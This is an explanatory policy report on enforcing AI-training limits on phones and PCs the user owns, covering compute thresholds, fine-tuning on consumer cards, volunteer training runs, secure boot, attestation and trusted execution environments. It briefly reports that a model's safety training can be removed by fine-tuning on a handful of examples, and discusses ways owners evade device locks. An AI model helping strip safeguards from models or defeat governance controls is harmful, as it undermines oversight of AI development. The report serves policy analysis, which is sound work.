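# Enforcing limits on AI training that runs on hardware the user owns

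## What it means to limit training on a machine someone else owns

A training limit is a rule or technical measure that restricts how people use computers to build or alter artificial intelligence models. Most proposals for such limits concern data centres, where a few companies run thousands of specialised chips. Phones, laptops and desktop computers with a graphics card (a GPU, the chip that does most AI arithmetic) raise a different problem, because their owners can open them, disconnect them from the network and replace their software. Whether anyone can enforce a limit on such an owner depends a good deal on what the limit targets and how much computation the forbidden training needs.

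### Models and locks

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. As Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes it, the chips take a batch of data, change the weights slightly so that the model fits the batch better, share the change with the other chips and go on to the next batch. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) divides training into pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on far less data. Inference means running the model, for instance to answer a question, and doesn't change the weights. Many developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and the owner of a machine can start fine-tuning one at home.

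The locks that might limit training use a small set of tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key signs a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its chips, and device makers put many of their checks there. None of these tools stops anything unless code on the machine, which is in the owner's possession, makes the check and refuses to continue.

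### What a limit can target

The simplest limit caps the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure: a model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). A compute meter, a proposed circuit that counts a chip's operations and can stop the chip at a limit, would apply this kind of threshold in hardware. But counting operations doesn't show what they were for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways around a computation threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: to fine-tune an existing model, to transfer abilities from a larger model, to enlarge a model after its first training, or to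 use the extra computation at inference.

A developer who publishes weights often has a narrower worry, that someone will train away that particular model's safeguards. The amount of computation hardly matters here. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, and a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. The weakness isn't limited to open weights, since Qi and colleagues did this both to Llama-2, whose weights Meta publishes, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can monitor its service or close it, while Meta has no such control over a copy of Llama-2 on somebody's hard disk.

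A limit might instead apply to the training code or the data, so that a device runs only training programs with an approved signature, or accepts only training data whose hash is on a list. This would cover small fine-tuning jobs that a cap on computation misses. It is also the most intrusive option, because training is software that does the same ordinary arithmetic as other programs. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports that multiplying by the model's fixed weights took 87% of the time for a training step on an iPhone, and inference relies on the same kind of multiplication. If a device must refuse unapproved training code but cannot reliably tell it from other code, it has to refuse unapproved code in general.

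Limits also differ in when they act. Prevention stops the forbidden training from running. Detection lets it run but leaves a trace that someone else can read, while deterrence leaves the machine alone and threatens its owner with a penalty afterwards. Ansari's survey of twenty proposed mechanisms uses a related division into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Most of the mechanisms that Ansari rates as highly feasible are forms of monitoring or administrative measures such as export controls. Detection is weaker on a home computer, because the owner can keep it off the network, where it can't report to anyone. This weakens deterrence too, because the threat of a fine only deters people who think they might be caught.

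### When the owner is the opponent

Three parties besides the owner have a stake in the outcome. The chip maker designs the hardware and holds the keys that sign its firmware. The model developer decides whether to publish weights and in what form. The regulator sets the rules but normally doesn't touch the machine.

In ordinary computer security, the owner and the maker both want to keep out an attacker, who is a thief or a stranger on the network. The owner helps by choosing a password, installing updates and locking the door. When the maker limits training, the attacker is the owner, who can work on the device for months, can buy another if it breaks, and has good reason to skip updates that would fix weaknesses in the limit. The maker has to hide a secret inside the device and then sell the device to the person who should not learn the secret.

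Companies that train models on volunteers' computers face a version of this problem. Pluralis Research did so in 2026, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the volunteer machines as "hardware the operator neither owns nor can control". Pluralis had no privileged access to them. It could check that a joining machine ran an unmodified copy of its program, issue a signed credential that soon expired, and decline to renew the credential of anyone who misbehaved. These measures give Pluralis leverage, but only because the volunteers want to be in the network. Someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own needs no credential, so the threat of exclusion would not deter them.

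A limit that takes skill to defeat can still fail widely, because one skilled owner can do the work for all the others. A class break is a break that, once found, works on every device or copy of the same design. If a flaw in the firmware of a popular graphics card lets software switch off a limit, the person who finds it can publish a program that other owners only have to run. A break that requires opening each chip in a laboratory spreads much more slowly, because somebody has to repeat the work for every device. So for mass-market hardware, whether a typical owner could defeat the limit matters less than whether anyone can, and whether they can distribute the break as software.

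Owners differ in their resources and in how easily they can be deterred. A hobbyist has a few machines and little money, but can use whatever others publish. A company can hire engineers, but it also has assets, auditors and staff who might report it, so deterrence works best on companies. A state can pay for laboratories and may write the law that applies to it. Ansari similarly distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, and concludes that governance hardware should follow the model of nuclear inspections and aim to be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof. Interference with tamper-evident hardware leaves visible marks. This standard seems right for treaties about data centres. It works badly for consumer devices, because marks on a chip matter only if an inspector looks for them, and nobody is going to inspect every home with a gaming PC.

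Whether the hardware is rented matters more than any of these differences. A customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company never holds the hardware. The company already records usage for billing and can close the account. Ansari rates both measures as deployable today, but notes that neither can reach machines on the user's own premises. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that large centralised sites attract regulators because they are easy to detect and few parties control them. Home machines are hard to detect, and many people control them. Common consumer cards draw 80 to 150 watts, according to *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025), and the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues tested drew about 4 watts for training, so an electricity meter would not reveal that training was taking place.

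### How much computation training takes

A simple rule gives the computation that training needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the word pieces in which it reads text. The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token. Running the model forward takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how every weight should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and gets 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

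Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as several dozen novels, is a fairly ambitious home project. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. A good consumer card that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second finishes in 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes.

Measurements support the assumed speed. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 32 billion parameters on four RTX 4090s, Nvidia's top consumer card of 2022, and sustained about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each. In a separate run on a single card, an 8-billion-parameter model processed 1,852 tokens per second, a rate at which the 10 million tokens would take 90 minutes. However, their workstation had a terabyte of main memory, far more than a home PC has.

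At the same speed, a card running without a break for 30 days does about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take one card about 3,200 years, or about 39,000 cards running for a month if pooling them wasted nothing. Gomes reports that the European Commission's indicative mark for a general-purpose model is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, but even that would take nearly 390 cards running for a month.

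Home hardware therefore matters mainly for fine-tuning. No single owner is going to pretrain a leading model at home or reach a cap set at the EU's level. Lowering the cap would not help much, because a limit low enough to stop the 80-minute job would also stop the card after 80 minutes of inference or any other metered work at the same speed.

### What consumer hardware can fine-tune

Memory is usually a tighter constraint than speed. Full fine-tuning with the standard method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, because the machine has to store the weights, the proposed changes to them and several running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB, plus room for intermediate results. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) notes that the largest memory on a consumer Nvidia card grew only from 24 GB in 2020 to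 32 GB in 2025. Many common cards have 6 to 12 GB.

There are two well-established ways around the extra memory that training needs. One is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter, usually with a method known as LoRA. Geyko and colleagues explain that this removes nearly all of the extra memory but only about a third of the arithmetic, because every token still has to pass through the whole frozen model in both directions. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them also saves memory, but adds roughly that third back, so 6 is still a fair multiplier. The other way is to keep the model in the computer's main memory and move it through the graphics card one layer at a time. With Yang and Wen's system, which does this, an individual can fine-tune every weight of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at almost full speed on one RTX 4080 card in a PC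 with 128 GB of memory. On a high-end PC with 256 GB, the system handles models of up to 24 billion parameters without slowing down, and up to 90 billion if it also uses solid-state drives.

Some of the headline results require more than a home PC. Yang and Wen mention models above 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090 in their abstract, but their 256 GB machine could not handle models that large. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training models of over 100 billion parameters on one GPU, also by relying on main memory. Even so, an owner can add main memory without buying a different graphics card, so restricting the memory of consumer cards would constrain fine-tuning less than the cards' specifications suggest.

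Phones are much less capable, but they can train models too. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) puts the memory of typical 2025 phones at 4 to 16 GB, which on most of them is too little to fully fine-tune even a 1-billion-parameter model. Geyko and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro by compressing its weights to 4 bits each and training only an adapter. One run over a user's 405 past product reviews took 1.74 hours and just under half a battery charge. The phone overheated within minutes and slowed to about 85 tokens per second, roughly half its starting speed. At that rate, 10 million tokens would take about a day and a half and eight full charges. Small jobs are still practical, and in Geyko and colleagues' tests, adapters trained on the phone did as well as those trained on a server.

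Their study also shows what happens when software makers neglect training. Apple's MLX framework included a fast routine for the backward pass, but no other code called it and it gave wrong results, so training used a slower general-purpose routine and the same 405-review run took 2.55 hours. Geyko and colleagues repaired the fast routine, and the framework now uses it by default. The lack of support for training had added less than an hour to the run, and only until outsiders fixed it. The hard limits on the iPhone came from its operating system, which shuts down any program that uses more than about 6 GB of memory and would not let the training continue in the background.

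### Training over the internet

If one card is too slow for pretraining, owners might pool many, but communication between them is the obstacle. Chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second over very fast links, whereas Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second. Training a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over such home connections would take about 5,000 years with the most straightforward method. Researchers have drastically cut the traffic by letting machines work alone for longer between exchanges and by compressing what they send.

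Pluralis Research's training run in May and June 2026 is the best evidence of what individually owned machines can do with these methods. Its Agora system split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages, so that each machine held only one. It compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold, and every 20 steps it averaged 5% of the weights across the machines that shared a stage. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, at most about 60 at a time, and the network processed 500 billion tokens. It was 63% as efficient as a data-centre baseline, measured in tokens per unit of available computing power. Training continued even though volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

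A good share of the contributed machines were probably servers or rented machines rather than home computers. Contributors needed a card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory and a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The median contributor had 504 GB of main memory, and 22% of the machines used a data-centre card. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages itself, along with four machines in each of the five stages between. The supply of machines was also limited. Avraham and colleagues counted requests to join from 612 distinct internet addresses over the whole run, ten times what Pluralis could admit at once but far fewer than 39,000.

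Larger models have been trained over the internet, but on different hardware. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with open participation. Its test scores are broadly comparable to those of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The team expected each participant to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

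| Training job | Hardware | FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | One consumer card, 80 minutes | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1/21,000,000 |
| Anything one card can do in 30 days | One consumer card | 2.6 × 10^20 | 1/39,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | About 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis's own machines | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/325 |
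| Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | Participants with eight or more data-centre chips each | 4.8 × 10^23 (by the rule above) | 1/21 |
| Hypothetical 100-day run at Folding@home's peak (Epoch AI) | Volunteers' computers | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times |

The last row shows why the gap may not be permanent. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing effort so far, and an AI network of that size could cross the EU's threshold in under two months. Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about 5-fold for the largest runs in data centres. At the end of 2025 the internet runs were about a thousand times smaller, so even if both trends held, catching up would take five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough computing power to do it this decade. It adds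 that they limit the reach of rules that rely on training happening in large data centres.

A training run pooled across volunteers' machines is much easier to regulate than a single owner. Pluralis published a live dashboard of its run, decided which machines could join, and hosted parts of the model that the rest needed in order to train. A regulator who wanted to stop the run could have gone to Pluralis without touching the volunteers' machines. An owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model on one graphics card doesn't depend on an organiser, so any limit on that owner has to work on the device itself or through the law.

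## How phones and computers refuse software their makers have not approved

An iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved. Apple built this lock for security, but any training limit written into a device's software would need a similar lock, since the owner could otherwise install a version of the system without the limit.

### From the chip to the app

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of software checks the signature on the next one before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* gives the sequence for an iPhone:

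1. The main processor runs the Boot ROM, a small program that the factory builds into the chip and that nobody can change afterwards. It contains Apple's public key. The Boot ROM is the phone's root of trust, which means that every later check relies on it and nothing checks the Boot ROM itself.
2. The Boot ROM checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if Apple signed it.
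3. The bootloader checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what all other programs can do.

Apple keeps the matching private key, so an owner who alters the bootloader cannot sign the altered version, and the Boot ROM will refuse it. MIT PDOS's *Case study*, a set of course notes on iPhone security, points out that nobody can update the Boot ROM. A flaw in it therefore lasts as long as the phone. If a later stage fails its check, the phone stops in a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

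Once the kernel is running, it applies the same rule to apps. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all code must be signed with a certificate from Apple, which verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. Outside the EU, Apple also requires every app to come from its App Store, after automated and human review. The phone checks signatures again as it loads code into memory, so altering an app after installation doesn't get around the signing requirement.

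The signature doesn't restrict what an app calculates, though, and weights and training text need no signature because they are data. Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned a model on an iPhone 17 Pro despite the lock. Apple could reject apps that train models, which is probably the most effective limit anyone could introduce quickly on iPhones. Reviewers would still have to distinguish those apps from the many that only run models, which do much the same arithmetic.

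Android phones follow a similar sequence, but each manufacturer holds its own signing key. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that the phone hashes small parts of the system whole, compares the results with signed values and will not start Android if they differ. The main system files are too large for this, so the phone checks them piece by piece with a hash tree. The manufacturer divides the files into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until one root hash remains to be signed. Changing any bit of the files changes the root. A 4-gigabyte system has about a million 4-kilobyte blocks, and if each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, the phone can check any one of them against the root with four hash calculations. If the phone finds a change while running, it restarts, shows a warning and will not use the damaged data.

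Many owners can turn these checks off, though. An unlocked Android bootloader starts an unsigned system after showing a warning for ten seconds, according to Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*. The only penalty for unlocking is that it erases the owner's data. Google's Pixel phones also let owners install their own public key, so that the phone accepts systems signed by either the owner or the manufacturer (Android Open Source Project's *Device state*). The manufacturer decides whether owners have these options. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system based on Android, expect Google to start locking Pixel bootloaders, according to Rudra's (2026) *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*.

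A Mac starts with the same rules as an iPhone but, unlike an iPhone, has a setting called Permissive Security that lets owners build, sign and start their own kernels (Apple, 2026). To reach it, someone has to hold down the power button and enter a recovery system, which malicious software cannot do.

According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the hardware manufacturer of a Windows PC usually owns the top Secure Boot key, the manufacturer and Microsoft both manage the list of accepted signers, and Microsoft updates a second list of software that PCs must refuse. An owner can switch Secure Boot off in the firmware menu. Even with it on, Windows and Linux normally run any program the owner installs, signed or not.

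Microsoft has also been careful not to let its keys stop PCs from working. Its three original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, expired between 24 June and 19 October 2026 (Hicks, *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*, 2025). Microsoft states in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a PC without the replacements "will still start and operate normally", though it misses new protections for the start-up process.

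So the lock is tightest on the iPhone and loosest on the PC with a graphics card, which can fine-tune far larger models.

### Keeping old versions out

If a manufacturer added a training limit in a system update, the owner could remove the limit by reinstalling the previous version, which would still carry a valid signature. Manufacturers already face this problem with security fixes. An attacker who briefly controls a phone could install an older system with a known weakness, restart into it and take permanent control.

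Android records the lowest acceptable software version in storage that reveals tampering, and refuses to run anything older. Google made this mandatory in its rules for Android 9 (Android Open Source Project, *9.10. Device Integrity*). Some manufacturers keep the record in fuses, tiny links in the hardware that software can burn through but never repair. If three burnt fuses stand for version 3, no later command can return the phone to version 2.

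Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (January 2026) passed on reports that updates from OnePlus, a Chinese phone maker, burnt such a fuse in the OnePlus 13, the OnePlus 15 and several related models. Owners who then installed an older system, or an unofficial one built for the older firmware, could be left with a phone that would not start, and the only known repair was a new motherboard. Eight days later, OnePlus said that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next routine update (Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026). OnePlus did not explain how it would reverse a burnt fuse, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary pause. Other manufacturers have been reluctant to raise the fuse version because they may want to test older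 releases on the same phones (Copperhead's *Verified boot*).

Apple uses a server instead, as its *Secure software updates* describes. During an update, the phone sends Apple's server a hash of each part of the new system, the chip's unique number and a fresh random number. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs the hashes together with the chip number. At start-up, the phone accepts only software that Apple signed for that chip, so an owner cannot copy an old approved system from another phone. Apple retires a version by no longer signing it. The server check also avoids a weakness of version numbers stored on the device. With stored numbers, a computer that last recorded version 1 will accept version 2, even if the current version is 5 and version 2 has known flaws.

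Neither method forces anyone to update. Apple's server has to approve every new installation, but a phone can keep its current system without approval. A training limit delivered by update would apply to new devices and to existing ones whose owners accepted it. Anyone who planned to train models could decline the update, though they would also miss later security fixes.

### What a phone's secure enclave does

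A secure enclave is a small protected processor that guards a device's most sensitive keys. Apple's version has its own Boot ROM, its own signed operating system and encrypted memory that the main processor can't read. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, each one contains a random key that the chip generates during manufacture and Apple never sees. Software can use the enclave to encrypt data with this key but can't extract the key itself.

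The enclave also checks the user's face or fingerprint against stored records. It works with a separate storage chip that counts wrong passcodes and erases the protected data after too many, for instance ten on an iPhone. On chips from the A10 onwards, the enclave can create keys that depend on both the device's secret and a hash of the enclave's own software. Some Apple services use these keys to check remotely which version of that software is running.

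Apple's Secure Enclave runs at a low clock speed, handles small tasks and does not train AI models. Its only neural-network work is to turn images of the user's face or eyes into a form it can compare. On recent chips it uses the phone's main AI accelerator for this, and a hardware controller clears the accelerator's state whenever it switches between the enclave and ordinary apps. Apple describes no function that lets the enclave count or inspect the operations those apps run on the accelerator.

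The enclave has less control over which operating systems can run than policy papers sometimes suggest. On an iPhone, the main processor's own Boot ROM starts the chain of checks. On a MacBook, the enclave will sign the owner's decision to start a kernel that Apple has never seen. The Mac's hardware could support a strict lock, but Apple chose to leave the decision to the owner. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that similar mechanisms could govern AI chips, but it overstates the enclave's role in stating that the enclave ensures that only legitimate operating systems can run on iPhones and MacBooks.

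### How a device proves what it is running

Secure boot controls what starts on the device, but it does not show a distant company what started. With remote attestation, the device sends the company a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running. On PCs, the statement is signed by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component now standard in consumer machines.

The TPM contains registers that software can extend but not overwrite. As the PC starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software and passes the hash to the TPM, which combines it with what the register already holds:

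new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value therefore depends on every piece and on their order. Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) notes that this lets a program that starts late establish what ran before it.

Here is one exchange between a PC and a game server, with made-up values far shorter than real ones. The PC starts with approved firmware, boot manager and kernel, which brings the register to 5c1e. The server picks a random number, 83f0, and sends it. The TPM signs the pair (5c1e, 83f0) with a private key that never leaves it, and the PC returns the signature. The server then makes four checks:

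- The key belongs to a genuine TPM, which a certificate from the manufacturer confirms.
- The signature is valid.
- The random number is 83f0.
- The value 5c1e matches approved software.

If all four succeed, the player gets into the game.

If the owner installs an altered kernel, the register ends at a907, and no program can set it back to 5c1e without restarting the PC. But the owner could have saved yesterday's signature on (5c1e, 83f0), which is still valid. The server rejects it because today's random number is 2b6d. If the server sent no random number, it would accept that saved signature forever. The number also has to be unpredictable, or the owner could collect signatures on future numbers while the approved kernel was running. If the server picks 128-bit numbers at random, an owner with a billion saved signatures has about a 3 in 10^30 chance of holding one that matches.

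A server may accept many versions of a system, so it often checks who signed the software rather than looking for one exact hash. In Epic's scheme, as Garrett (2026) describes it in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, the server confirms that the statement came from a real TPM, that Secure Boot was on and that the PC used accepted keys.

Attestation of this kind covers the software that starts the machine but reveals little about what the owner runs afterwards. A Linux PC with an approved kernel would pass Epic's start-up checks and could then fine-tune a model, because the training program is an ordinary application that the register never recorded.

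### The checks that games and banks make

Several popular PC games now require these features. Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot, which shuts out people who turned it off to run Linux alongside Windows (TechSpot, *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security*, 2026). League of Legends requires TPM 2.0 on Windows (Kicevski, *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*, 2026). Companies also reward players whose PCs are more secure. One game reserves "premium servers" for PCs with both features (Patskan, *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide*, 2026). Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, lets its anti-cheat program load only when needed on PCs that pass six security checks (Windows Forum, *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared*, 2026).

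In November 2026 Microsoft announced Windows baseline protection, which will make it much easier for apps to verify a PC's security by combining eight existing checks into a single pass or fail result. The checks include Secure Boot, a security processor and several rules about drivers (Killian, 2026, *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*). An app can request the result alone or a signed token that its developer verifies on a server, and each developer decides what happens to a PC that fails. Adobe, the game launcher Battle.net and the exam company Schoolyear are testing it before a general release planned for 2027, though TechSpot found that no tester had announced plans to lock anyone out. Microsoft intends to raise the standard with each version, so a PC that passes now could fail later even if its owner changes nothing.

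In October 2026 Epic announced a strict version for Linux, an anti-cheat system that accepts only kernels signed with keys on a list that Epic will maintain at first. Epic will pilot it in the game Fortnite. Owners who compile their own kernels would fail the check, even if their changes were harmless. Epic's reason is that cheating has become a billion-dollar market, in which sellers offer subscriptions to tools that need hardly any skill to use. These sellers have made a business of class breaks. The day after the announcement, Garrett, a developer who specialises in Linux security, judged that owners could get around the system fairly easily.

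Sanctions on hardware can also penalize the wrong person. Litchfield (2026) reports in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU* that a player of Riot's game Valorant said a second-hand processor came with its previous owner's ban. Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story.

On Android the main tool is Play Integrity, a Google service that gives an app's developer a signed verdict on the phone and its software. It replaced SafetyNet, which shut down fully in January 2025 (Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026)). The verdict comes in levels (explained in the anoni.net community's *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026)). A phone can reach the basic level with an unlocked bootloader and a system that Google hasn't certified. The next level requires a certified device and, since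 Android 13, proof from the hardware that the bootloader is locked and the manufacturer's certified system is running. GrapheneOS passes only the basic level. Its developers don't try to fool the stricter check, because any improvement by Google would undo their work.

The check causes problems for owners who changed their system for good reasons. According to user reports in the English edition of *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), the bank's app has intermittently blocked payments through the European service Wero on uncertified systems since mid-October, though it still opens and shows accounts. GrapheneOS users also cannot pay in shops with Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that this matters most in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live and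 there are few alternatives. Sneddon (2026) reports in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* that Mozilla is adding support for the check to the Firefox browser, so it may spread well beyond payments.

GrapheneOS's developers object that such rules reward Google's approval rather than security. For example, they accuse the finance app Revolut of blocking GrapheneOS while still supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018 (Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*). The developers have an interest in the dispute, but their general point is right. Attestation shows that software is on someone's approved list, so its value depends on how that list is made.

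### Why offline training escapes

All of these remote checks work because the owner wants something from a server, such as a match, a payment or an exam result. The server can refuse to provide it, but can't stop a program from running on the PC. Cheaters submit to attestation because they bought the game to play against other people.

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model needs nothing from a server, since the weights, the training text and the program are already on the disk. If a server did demand an attestation, the owner could ignore the request or disconnect the computer. Better cryptography would make an attestation harder to forge, but the owner has no reason to send one.

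A website that distributes models could require attestation before each download. It would have no leverage after the download finished, and a user could avoid the check by getting a copy from a friend.

A government could discourage owners from removing the limit by requiring banks and game companies to serve only devices whose systems restrict training. This would burden people with a single device and would probably stop many casual users. But an attestation covers only one device and the software it started with that day, so an owner could use one PC for banking and games and train on another that never has to provide an attestation. Removing the limit would then cost the owner roughly the price of a spare computer.

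A permanent record would give a checker somewhat more power. Samsung phones already burn a fuse when the owner unlocks the bootloader, according to Android Authority, and a device could in principle record forbidden training in the same way and report it at the next attestation. The device would have to detect the training as it happened, and the record would matter only if the owner later wanted to connect the device to a service that requires attestation.

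CNAS cites iPhones and game anti-cheat checks as evidence that hardware can enforce rules on chips after they are sold. The iPhone is the better precedent for a training limit because it blocks unapproved software on the device itself, without a server. The game checks depend on a connection that offline training lacks. Every device owner has physical access, and CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has it.

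The remaining possibility is to make training depend on something the owner doesn't have, such as a decryption key. A developer could publish a model only in encrypted form and release the key only to devices that pass attestation. The device would have to decrypt and run the model without letting its owner read the weights, which requires a protected area far larger and faster than a phone's secure enclave.

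## Trusted execution environments on processors and AI accelerators

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not meant to read or change. Cloud companies offer TEEs so that customers can process private data on a rented server without trusting the staff who run it. A model developer could use the same kind of hardware to let people fine-tune a model at home without seeing its weights. The untrusted party would then be the computer's owner rather than the cloud staff.

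### How the hardware isolates a program

An operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes two ways to do so. The hardware can keep all other software out of a region of memory, or it can encrypt data whenever it leaves the processor for the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. A TEE also hashes the program at launch and signs the hash, so that a distant server can check which program the TEE contains. This check is called remote attestation.

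Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, splits the processor into a normal world and a secure world and blocks the normal world from the secure world's memory. Phone makers use it for small jobs such as protecting cryptographic keys. Intel's SGX protects a single application from everything else on the machine by running it in a memory region called an enclave. Early versions of both had little protected memory, and developers had to write software specially for them.

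Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can usually read their memory, but with TDX or SEV-SNP it can read only encrypted data. Developers can run ordinary software inside the virtual machine, including a standard training program. However, the virtual machine's operating system must also be secure, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to switch off the checks that run there.

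All of these designs protect the main processor, but the GPU does most of the computation in training and has its own memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this mode works alongside TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data and commands they exchange. In a server with several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU releases the keys for these exchanges only after the attestations from both the processor and the GPU pass. The operator can then run a model on the server without being able to read the weights or the training text.

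Software outside a TEE can still observe when and where the program inside it uses memory, and researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets from side effects of this kind.

### Which machines have one

Nvidia offers the confidential mode on data-centre chips such as the H100 and B200 but has not offered it on its GeForce gaming cards. Google and Apple have described protected accelerators for their own AI servers. Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *DistilLock* that GPUs with a TEE are not yet common outside data centres.

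Consumer processors have become less suited to enforcing limits this way. TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors. Intel once included SGX in ordinary PCs, where its uses included protecting high-resolution film playback, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued this consumer version, partly because of its performance. A new gaming PC therefore has no protected area in which a language model could train at a useful speed. Chip makers would have to add one to future consumer cards, and owners could keep using their existing cards.

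### How much it slows training

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with Nvidia's confidential computing mode on and off on one server with eight B200s. Training was 10–13% slower with the mode on. For example, one step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and the entire slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. When they trained the same model with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic but not this traffic, the slowdown rose to 24%.

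Confidential mode reduced inference speed by only 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with standard software on a single GPU. One reason is that each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds. Each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and speed fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Software that bundles its commands avoids most of this delay.

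A home PC with one GPU has no traffic between GPUs to encrypt, so a job that fits in the GPU's memory would probably lose less than 10% of its speed. But many home jobs don't fit, and systems such as Yang and Wen's handle them by repeatedly copying the model's layers from main memory to the GPU. The confidential mode slows this copying. On Asad and Grunseid's server, it cut the transfer speed from 51.6 gigabytes per second to between 3.5 and 10, depending on the test. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so copying them once would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. A new standard for connecting devices should remove much of this delay, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

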